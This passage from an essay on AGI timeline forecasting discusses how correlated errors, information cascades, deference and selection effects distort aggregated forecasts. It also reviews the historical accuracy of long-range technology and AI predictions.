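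Grok 4 ranked third by itself but was the hardest model to replace. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the best combination without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two gave similar forecasts and each could replace the other. These differences are small and have no confidence intervals, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on. They consider the ranking of the models' contributions more reliable than the sizes.

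They explain the gain with an identity for squared errors:

$$\text{error of the average}^2 = \text{average of the squared errors} - \text{variance of the forecasts}$$

Suppose three forecasters say 2030, 2035 and 2046, and AGI arrives in 2040. Their average is 2037, which misses by three years, while the closest individual forecast misses by five. If all three had said 2035, the average would also have missed by five years, because averaging identical forecasts can't improve on them.

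However, differences between forecasters don't guarantee that their average will beat the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models got 84.3% of the answers right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer, so that answer often won the vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that none of the mixtures they tried was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model.

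The best forecaster is easier to pick after seeing the answers. For AGI, someone would have to pick one beforehand, mostly from forecasters' records on other kinds of question. Low correlation isn't enough to make a forecaster worth including, because adding random noise to their dates lowers the correlation of their errors with everyone else's but makes the dates worse.

### When nobody knows the correlation

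If nobody can estimate ρ, one cautious approach is to choose a rule that performs as well as possible under the worst correlation. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are related. They prove that when there are only two possible states of the world and two available actions, using the best source and ignoring the rest is always one of the safest rules.

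A planner might have to choose between two plans, one suited to AGI arriving by 2030 and the other to AGI arriving later. Three forecasters predict which will happen, and each is right 70% of the time, whichever outcome occurs. The majority is right 78% of the time if the forecasters are independent, but 70% of the time if they are copies of each other.

A majority vote can do much worse than that. Suppose all three forecasters are right in 55% of cases, and each is the only one right in another 15%. Each forecaster is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 55% of the time. If the planner follows only one forecaster, they will be right 70% of the time whatever the correlation.

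A planner who chooses this guarantee gives up the eight percentage points if the forecasters are independent. Forecasters are also unlikely to be related in the way that most harms a majority vote. A planner who knows even roughly how the forecasts depend on each other can usually do better than by planning for the worst case.

For more complicated decisions, the safest rule may use several sources, but with two states and $n$ actions it never needs more than $n-1$. In an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, an investor decides whether to buy each of two assets, one of which pays off in the first state and the other in the second. The investor has two sources, each better suited to a different asset. Using a single source for both decisions guarantees an expected payoff of 2.3, while using each source for the asset it suits better guarantees 2.6, regardless of how the sources are correlated.

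With three or more states, even a choice between two actions can require more than one source. AGI could arrive in any of many years, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone should adopt a single forecaster's whole timeline. It applies best to a yes-or-no decision about a single deadline, and only if the planner knows how reliable each forecaster is, which nobody knows for AGI. A planner who trusts one forecaster more than the others could still use that forecast as a starting point.

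## How forecasters influence one another

Forecasters who start with separate evidence can still end up with correlated errors, because someone who moves their date towards a colleague's takes on part of the colleague's error. This can happen even if everyone is honest and reasons well.

### Information cascades

Two papers from 1992 showed how sensible people can end up ignoring what they know: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In an information cascade, people speak in turn, and from some point on everyone repeats the earlier speakers, whatever their own evidence suggests.

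Imagine ten people who take turns saying whether AGI will arrive before 2035. Yes and no are equally likely at first, and each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each person hears all the earlier answers, then gives the answer they think is more likely. In a tie, they go with their own evidence.

The first two people to answer both have evidence for yes, so they say yes. The third has evidence for no, but she can infer that the first two had evidence for yes. Two pieces of evidence for yes and one for no leave the probability of yes at 70%, so she also says yes. The fourth person knows she would have said yes either way, so he learns nothing from her answer. Like her, he has only the first two answers and his own evidence to go on, so he says yes whatever his evidence is, and so does everyone after him.

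Ten people have said yes, but an outsider can infer only the first two people's evidence. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the chance that the answer is yes is about 84%, the same as for two independent reports. If all ten had reported their own evidence and it had all pointed to yes, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1.

| People saying yes | Chance of yes, if each reports their own evidence | Chance of yes, in a cascade |
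|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 84% |

Cascades can also start in the wrong direction. The first two pieces of evidence are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. So a cascade is wrong in 9 out of every 58 cases, or about 16%, and later speakers don't correct it, however many there are. The chance that a cascade has formed by the time ten people have spoken is 99%. When Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt recreated this situation in the laboratory, cascades formed consistently, and some were wrong because the early evidence was misleading.

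A cascade is easy to overturn because so little evidence supports it. If an eleventh person has evidence for "no" that is right 90% of the time, the chance of "yes" falls to 38%. The same evidence would lower the chance only to 99.8% if there were ten independent pieces of evidence for "yes".

Timelines should be less prone to cascades than yes-or-no answers, because a probability reveals more about the speaker's evidence. If the third speaker had stated a probability, she would have said 70%. With evidence for yes, she would have said 93%, so everyone after her could have told which evidence she had. But people often describe their views only as "short timelines" or "long timelines", which hides that difference. Even an exact probability is hard to interpret unless listeners know how much the speaker deferred to others.

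### Seeing other people's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people exchange only numbers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each student six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and nothing on the rest. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform.

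When students saw each other's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective error didn't fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. Social influence lowered the group's score by about one point on a scale from 0, where the truth lies outside all 12 estimates, to 6, where it lies in the middle of them. The students still became more confident.

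The same thing can happen with dates. Three forecasters predict AGI in 2030, 2035 and 2046, an average of 2037. After seeing each other's dates, each moves halfway to the average, giving 2033.5, 2036 and 2041.5. The average is still 2037, but the range has shrunk from 16 years to 8. If AGI arrives in 2044, it will fall outside the new range, although the original range included that year.

Adjusting helped two of the three forecasters, whose dates are now closer to 2044, but it did not help anyone combining the forecasts. The average still misses by seven years, and the spread of dates no longer shows how uncertain the group was.

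Social influence can also improve the average. For *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Some answered alone. The others were placed in networks of 40 and revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to.

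In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, about as Lorenz and colleagues would have expected. But the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%, and the error of its median by 12%. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. This tendency to revise less held even after accounting for the fact that accurate people often started closer to their neighbours' average.

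In networks where one person had far more connections than the rest, the group instead moved towards that person's first answer. The group's average improved if this answer lay in the direction of the truth and got worse if it didn't.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that neither concentrated nor evenly spread influence is always better. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first estimates had a long tail of very high values, and to hurt otherwise. In a long-tailed distribution, a few very high guesses dominate the average. In the Zurich experiment, the average first guess at Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. A central person chosen at random probably won't have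 made one of the very high guesses, so giving that person extra influence usually makes the average less extreme.

Some forecasters put a lot of probability on very late dates for AI, but this long tail is a weak reason for everyone to follow a few prominent forecasters. Prominent forecasters aren't chosen at random, and they may be prominent because their views are striking. Taking the median also guards against wild guesses, without anyone having to defer.

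### Counting one source several times

People in a cascade give too little weight to their own evidence. They can also give too much weight to what they hear, by counting a source again each time somebody repeats it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. One group saw the four estimates directly, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer is their average, 7.75.

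A second group saw A's estimate and three messages, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer, so they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They had the same information as the first group, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. But averaging the four messages gives 9.9, because it gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

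Enke and Zimmermann explained all of this in detail, and participants had to pass a test on it before starting. On average, they still counted A's estimate partly as new each time it came up. Most people either got it right or double counted almost fully. Each group had 47 people, and those who saw the mixed messages earned an average of €10.25, compared with €12.92 for the others.

Most participants could do the arithmetic to correct for a repeated source once they noticed it. The bias almost disappeared when they had only two messages to process, and it largely disappeared when the same people worked with both kinds of message, which drew their attention to the difference.

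Repetition is much harder to notice in AI timelines, because there are far more than four forecasts and no one tells the reader which ones partly repeat the others.

A reader who treats the answers in a cascade as independent can become extremely overconfident. The ten yes answers justify 84% confidence, but this reader will be 99.98% sure.

### Reasons to herd and reasons to stand out

Forecasters also care about their reputations. A financial analyst who gets a company's earnings wrong along with everyone else can blame bad luck, but one who is wrong alone may look incompetent. This is a reason to herd, or shade a forecast towards the consensus. But analysts also have an incentive to differ from the consensus, because clients have little reason to pay for an analyst who repeats it, and being right along with everyone else won't make an analyst famous.

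In *Who Herds?* (2006), Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati tested which incentive is stronger by checking whether actual earnings fell above or below each forecast. Similar forecasts alone wouldn't have been evidence of copying, because analysts who read the same news will give similar forecasts anyway.

Suppose the consensus is $1.00 a share and an analyst's honest estimate is $1.10, so that earnings are equally likely to come in above or below $1.10. If the analyst herds and publishes $1.05, earnings will beat the published figure more than half the time. If the analyst exaggerates and publishes $1.20, they will beat it less than half the time. For forecasts below the consensus, the test measures how often earnings fall short of the published figure. It then averages the two rates so that a recession, which lowers earnings generally, isn't mistaken for exaggeration in the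 forecasts above the consensus.

Many economists expected herding. Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite, that analysts exaggerated how far their own information took them from the consensus.

If AI forecasters do the same, estimating the correlation between their errors from the spread of their dates will give too low a figure, as it does when they use different definitions of AGI. The test requires known outcomes, so for now researchers could run it only on the benchmark questions that panels answer each year.

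### Who AI forecasters listen to

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who talk about their timelines had worked them out for themselves. He worried that everyone was treating everyone else's views as independent when those views all came from the same ten or so people. He gave that number only as an illustration and had no data yet.

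In a comment on the post, Evan Gaensbauer describes a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI was about to reach some threshold. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, so the dozen or more people were apparently repeating one forecast. The prediction came true about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis worked well in this case.

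In October 2022, Clarke then surveyed users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the results. The 91 respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra, whose model compares AI's computing needs with the brain's, and themselves, meaning they relied on their own reasoning. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else.

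The answers give some support to Clarke's suspicion. Apart from "myself", five people dominated them, and he put three of the five (Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky) in one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Kokotajlo and Christiano are also among the individual forecasters people quote in 2026. But the answers were more varied than Clarke had expected, and more people said they relied on their own reasoning.

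We can't tell from the survey how much of that reasoning was independent. Anyone on the forums could choose to answer, so the respondents may not be typical even of forum users, let alone of AI forecasters in general. The survey recorded how people ranked their sources but not how much weight they gave each one. Respondents also had to decide how thoroughly they must check someone else's argument before counting it as their own view. One commenter pointed out that admitting you have no view of your own is embarrassing, even in an anonymous survey. Some of the less popular names may themselves have deferred to the popular ones, in which case there were fewer independent sources than the answers suggest.

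Another commenter, Emrik, argues that people can defer without realising it. Someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may think the reasons persuaded them, when they mostly trusted the speaker. The reasons are also filtered, because people tend to pass on the arguments that support their conclusion.

Deference can also work in reverse. Geoffrey Miller, also commenting on Clarke's post, describes "anti-deference", in which people take a prominent sceptic's doubts as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Two people who react against the same sceptic will have related errors, just as if they had both followed him.

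### Selection into the field

People in a field can agree without influencing each other, because their views affected whether they joined it. Emrik gives the example of philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. Religious philosophers are presumably more likely to choose the subject.

The effect can be large. Suppose 20% of students expect AGI before 2040, and they are five times as likely as the others to go into AI safety. Then 80 people join from the second group for every 100 from the first, so 56% of the field expects AGI before 2040, compared with 20% of students, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything.

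The share of a field that holds a view is weak evidence for that view if holding it is a common reason to join the field. This doesn't make outsiders better judges, because some people join after looking carefully at the evidence, and they learn more once they are in.

### Why leaders might name early dates

Company leaders reach more people than most forecasters, and they have reasons to name early dates that have little to do with forecasting. An early date can help attract investors and staff, or persuade governments to prepare. Hassabis, as mentioned earlier, has acknowledged a similar motive to persuading governments. His dates have also changed quickly. Tom's Guide reports that in May 2026 he suggested around 2030, or possibly sooner, and later moved to 2028 or 2029.

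A listener can allow for a leader's other motives without thinking that he is lying. Suppose the listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within three years, and the leader would predict this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing the prediction should then raise the listener's estimate to 63%. If the leader's other motives increase the 20% to 60%, the estimate should rise only to 36%.

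If several leaders share the same motives, each additional forecast from them adds less evidence than it seems to. Those motives also encourage them to make statements that other forecasters will hear and may defer to.

### Four months of debate

Forecasters sometimes fail to influence one another where it would be useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, with four stages of deliberation, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

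At the end, the groups disagreed on most questions, and most of all on AI.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

The first three rows are about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The last is about whether a single system can pass several tests, including a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify it as a machine. Only some participants answered these questions, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answering any one of them.

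The institute's main report on the tournament concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. The gap at the end doesn't show this by itself, since it could have been wider at the start. The gap also remained in an unpaid survey afterwards, which defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%.

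One team's written summary gives a possible reason. The team wrote that its members disagreed mainly because some extrapolated from recent progress, while others looked back over 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Both sides knew about the recent progress and the failed predictions but disagreed about which mattered more, so further debate about the facts might not have resolved the disagreement.

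The same team did argue that, without strong reasons to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to outsiders such as Cotra and to the Metaculus forecast. But it also cited Karnofsky's estimates, which rest partly on Cotra's model, so it risked counting her model twice, an error Enke and Zimmermann found in the laboratory.

Months of discussion did not bring the experts and superforecasters into agreement, so herding between the two groups is unlikely. Their errors could still be correlated, and both groups mostly underestimated progress on the AI questions that have since resolved.

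### Writing down first estimates in private

The simplest protection against a cascade is for people to record their answers before they hear anyone else's. If eleven people do this, each with evidence that is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a cascade. With a hundred and one people, the majority would almost always be right.

The Zurich experiment supports this. Lorenz and colleagues combined the students' first, private answers with a geometric mean, which averages their logarithms and so reduces the effect of wild guesses. This average was closer to the truth than the individual answers in 77% of cases. Later rounds made the students more confident without making the group significantly more accurate.

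A private survey can stop respondents from influencing one another only while they are answering it. Panellists in LEAP or respondents to AI Impacts surveys may have spent years reading the same forecasts. Lorenz and colleagues make a similar point about public life, where people constantly learn from polls and the media what others think.

### Separating one's own view from deference

Forecasters can't forget what they have read, so the next best thing is to say how it affected them. An independent impression is what a person would believe from examining the evidence themselves, without deferring to others. A forecaster might have an independent impression of 2045 but decide that a colleague with a median of 2031 is just as good a judge, and so settle on 2038.

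All of this is reasonable, but an outsider who averages the two published dates counts the colleague's view one and a half times and gets 2034 or 2035 instead of 2038. If the forecaster says "2038, giving half the weight to my colleague", the outsider can work out the forecaster's own date of 2045. The AI Futures Project made this kind of correction possible by disclosing that Kokotajlo's estimate of uplift growth was partly deference.

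Clarke suggests similar wording for people who have done little work of their own. They could say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, or that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into her model without checking its assumptions.

No one seems to have tested whether this improves AI forecasts. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Enke and Zimmermann. When they drew people's attention to the separate estimates behind the messages, most stopped double counting. But their participants could calculate those estimates exactly, whereas forecasters have to guess what they would have thought if they had never heard from anyone else. Emrik warns that people's independent beliefs and the beliefs they hold after hearing from others tend to blur over time.

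### Structured discussion

Private estimates and independent impressions preserve information, but they don't help people learn from each other. Discussion can, if a few confident people don't dominate it. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer separately over several rounds, and a moderator shows them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Almaatouq and colleagues consider influence relatively equal in this method and more concentrated in open discussion, because some people are more talkative or persuasive.

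Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, cite several studies in which structured discussion improved human forecasts, in some cases even when the experts had all read the same background material. They then had groups of three language models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions separately, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. They took the median of each group's forecasts before and after this exchange.

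Log loss is a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to what actually happens. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together with the same information, discussion reduced their log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. This is like raising the probability they typically gave to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. When a group consisted of three copies of one model, scores got slightly worse after discussion.

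That fits with the high error correlations between answers from the same model, since copies that make similar errors can do little to correct each other. But the improvement for mixed groups is small and uncertain. It was the only significant result in four comparisons, and Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for making that many. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and theirs was 0.017. They also wanted to learn whether discussion helps by pooling different facts, but they couldn't tell because the extra facts they gave the models didn't improve even the first forecasts.

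It makes sense for AI forecasters to make private estimates first, discuss their reasons, and then publish both their original and revised numbers. Readers can later use the short-range questions to check whether discussion made the forecasts more accurate or only more alike.

How much each person revises their answer may also be useful. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes taking account of how strongly people hold to their first answers, and Becker and colleagues found that people who revised less tended to be more accurate. But that finding came from questions such as the number of calories in a meal, where few people have a reputation at stake. A forecaster who has publicly defended the same AGI date for years may keep it to protect their reputation.

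## The record of long-range forecasts

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the median expert's date for a survey. A survey of many experts therefore has the same weight as one journalist's guess.

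Predictions fifty years apart were common. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, more than any other range. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had put AI at similar distances. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem important but can't be proved wrong until the researcher's career is over. Armstrong and Sotala found less support for another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

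Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also concluded that experts' dates looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and both authors accepted the correction. The column recorded how each person had reached their date, with "expert authority" as one option. Experts who gave arguments for their dates therefore counted as non-experts, while non-experts who cited an expert could count as experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups.

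Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warns that the data are very sparse, but they suggest that people trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. The AGI researchers may have known more, or they may have chosen their field because they already thought AGI was close. Published dates are probably also earlier than the dates people typically expect, because someone who thinks AGI is at least a century away has little reason to announce it.

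### Always thirty years away

Platt's law is an old joke that AI is always about 30 years away. Armstrong and Sotala's collection supports only a loose version of it, since about a third of the predictions form a cluster, and that cluster is nearer 20 years. AI Impacts notes that older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest, and treats this as weak evidence that forecasters aren't responding much to what they learn.

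A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, which makes it 50% likely within 20 years. If ten years pass without the discovery, the yearly chance is still 3.4% and the median date is still 20 years away. The forecast date is now a decade later, but the forecaster hasn't made a mistake. There is even a 1 in 8 chance that 60 years would pass without the discovery, although by then the forecaster should suspect that 3.4% was too high.

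This defence doesn't work for people who extrapolate a trend. If AI needs a certain amount of computing power and computing power is growing as expected, the forecast date should stay the same and the time left should shrink every year. A trend forecaster whose date keeps moving later must have been wrong about either the trend or the requirement.

### Forecasts of other technologies

Nobody can yet confirm that a forecast of AGI was right, so evidence on how well people date new technologies has to come from other forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. By that standard, a forecast made in 2026 for 2036 would succeed if the event came between 2033 and 2039, and one for 2056 would succeed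 if it came between 2047 and 2065.

About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those 11 or more years ahead, even though the longer-range forecasts were allowed a larger margin of error. Across the whole collection, events were as likely to come sooner than forecast as later.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s publications, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. A forecast earned full marks if, in any country, the technology had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts could earn partial marks. The average score was 0.76.

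The two results differ partly because the studies graded different things. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020 and it appeared in 2004, Kott and Perconti would give the prediction full marks. Fye and colleagues would count a forecast of 2020 as a failure, because the weapon came 16 years early and their rule allowed an error of about seven years. Their rule is better suited to AGI timelines, since the dispute is mostly about when AGI will come.

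| Study | Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% succeeded |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more years ahead | Same | 14% succeeded |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s for 2020 | Technology exists by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |

Kott and Perconti's forecasts also did better on sensing, communication and other uses of information, where they averaged 0.87, than on weapons, vehicles and protection, where they averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar gap among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half happened in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication did. Albright suggested that computing's steady gains in performance and falls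 in cost were already visible in 1967. AI has similar trends, but they don't show how much capability AGI requires.

Carie Mullins prepared a larger study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. They also found that forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends beat those based on opinion. But they couldn't build a model to predict which forecasts would be accurate, so knowing a forecast's method and subject isn't enough to tell whether to trust it.

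Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is discouraging for expert surveys about AGI, because the main disagreement is about timing. LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance this century.

### Success rates without probabilities

These success rates don't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because calibration also depends on how confident they were. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Many used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which mean very different things to different people.

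Some studies discard forecasters' hedges. Kott and Perconti turned statements that a technology might exist if research went well into statements that it would exist. This made the forecasts easier to grade, but it penalises a cautious forecaster as heavily as a confident one. They also didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted.

Vague wording also makes some forecasts hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" was. Researchers can drop forecasts like this, but then the record covers only people who made clear forecasts. Mullins's team verified fewer than half of the forecasts it extracted.

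A high success rate may also mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can correctly predict that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. Researchers can check for this by comparing the forecasts with a simple rule, such as continuing the existing trend, but such comparisons are rare. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used as a baseline. He commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which aimed to verify at least 400 long-range forecasts, but he found its results hard to learn from too.

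Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts come closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock asked precise questions with a fixed set of answers, some about events 25 years away. But when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions had been resolved, and "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. He also chose questions that let forecasters start from how often similar things had happened before, and there is no such record for AGI.

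### The error bars of physicists

Unlike most technology forecasts, measurements of physical constants come with stated uncertainties that can be checked against later measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, made this comparison and found that physicists consistently understated their errors. *Systematic errors in physical constants*, an article in *Physics Today*, reports that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the errors they had estimated.

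In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792, so he missed by four times his stated error. Other measurements from around that time were also too low, by roughly 15 to 25 kilometres per second, and their agreement made the wrong value look more certain.

Physicists may have caused some of this agreement. An experimenter may look harder for a fault in the equipment after a surprising result than after an expected one. New measurements then tend to land near the old ones, even if everyone works honestly and in separate laboratories. AI forecasters could do the same by rechecking a model that gives 2090 more carefully than one that gives 2035.

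Anyone who recommends a value also has to choose how cautious to be. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this a dilemma of safety versus precision. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but a narrower one is more useful if it does.

AI forecasters probably understate their uncertainty at least as much as physicists did, because they have no equipment to test and get much less feedback. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. These officials were also overwhelmingly overconfident, despite strong incentives to be accurate.

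### How the dates have drifted

Forecasters can also reveal a problem before the event happens, by the way they revise their dates. Portfolio gives AI Impacts' headline dates for high-level machine intelligence in each round of its survey:

| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years away | Change since last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 12 years earlier |
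| Late 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

These surveys didn't follow Platt's law. If they had, the date forecast in 2024 would have been 2069, still 45 years away. Most of the change in the forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The drift looks less steady if the series starts earlier. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that surveys before 2016 gave median dates between 2035 and 2050. The most comparable answer in the 2016 survey was 2057, so the dates had moved later despite rapid progress in machine learning. Grace thinks a stricter definition may explain part of the change. The 2042 date given in 2024 is within the range of those early surveys, although much less time now remains until then.

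Some of the drift could also come from changes in who answered. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia put machine intelligence 30 years away on average, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. A different mix of respondents could move the headline date by years. The wording of the question matters even more. In the latest round, the forecasts for machine intelligence and full automation were 56 years apart, about three times the whole drift since 2016.

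Metaculus forecasts have moved in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours, its forecasters put general AI about 50 years away in 2020, and by the end of 2024 their median was 2031. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033, and in July it was October 2032. The move towards later dates was much smaller than the earlier move towards sooner ones, but anyone who expected the first trend to continue would have been wrong.

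### Predicting the next revision

If a forecaster expects to give an earlier date next year, it's natural to ask why they don't give it now. Someone who uses all the available information should already have allowed for whatever they expect to learn. In terms of probabilities, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might give tomorrow:

$$P_{\text{today}} = E[P_{\text{tomorrow}}]$$

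A good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, so the shorthand people often use, that they can't, is slightly too strong. Suppose AI is on either a fast path or a slow path, each equally likely at first, and each year's news points to the right path 70% of the time. If the first year's news points to the fast path, the forecaster raises the probability of that path from 50% to 70%. The next year's news then has a 58% chance of pointing the same way, so another increase is more likely than not.

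But the possible decrease is larger. News of fast progress would raise the probability to about 84.5%, while news of slow progress would lower it to 50%:

$$0.58 \times 84.5\% + 0.42 \times 50\% \approx 70\%$$

The average revision is zero, even though the direction is partly predictable.

This rule applies to probabilities and averages, but not to median dates. In the earlier example of a discovery with a 3.4% yearly chance, the forecaster's median date moves a year later with every year that passes without the discovery. This shift is almost certain to happen and involves no error. Because waiting tends to push dates later, the AI researchers must have seen strong evidence, or changed how they read the evidence, to move their dates 19 years earlier.

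A run of revisions in one direction is still suspicious, because people who update too slowly would produce the same pattern. Someone who should move from 2060 to 2040 but stays too close to their previous date each time might say 2055, then 2050, then 2045, and anyone who noticed the habit could predict the next revision.

Three revisions aren't enough to establish such a habit. If revisions toward earlier and later dates were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. In the example with the fast and slow paths, a perfect forecaster would make three revisions in the same direction 37% of the time ($0.7^3 + 0.3^3$). If AI really is on the fast path, most of the news will point that way, and in hindsight the forecaster will seem to have been too slow to update, even though nobody could have known at the start which way the revisions would go. Adding more forecasters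 doesn't help much, since those who shortened their timelines after ChatGPT were mostly reacting to the same surprise.

Extrapolating the drift to correct for it would also be risky. AI Impacts' survey date moved about 2.4 years earlier per year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, the survey date would match the current year around 2030. At the faster pace since 2022, it would do so in 2026 or 2027. Both calculations assume that respondents will keep making the same mistake at the same rate, but they may have learned from it, or their earlier forecasts may not have been mistaken.

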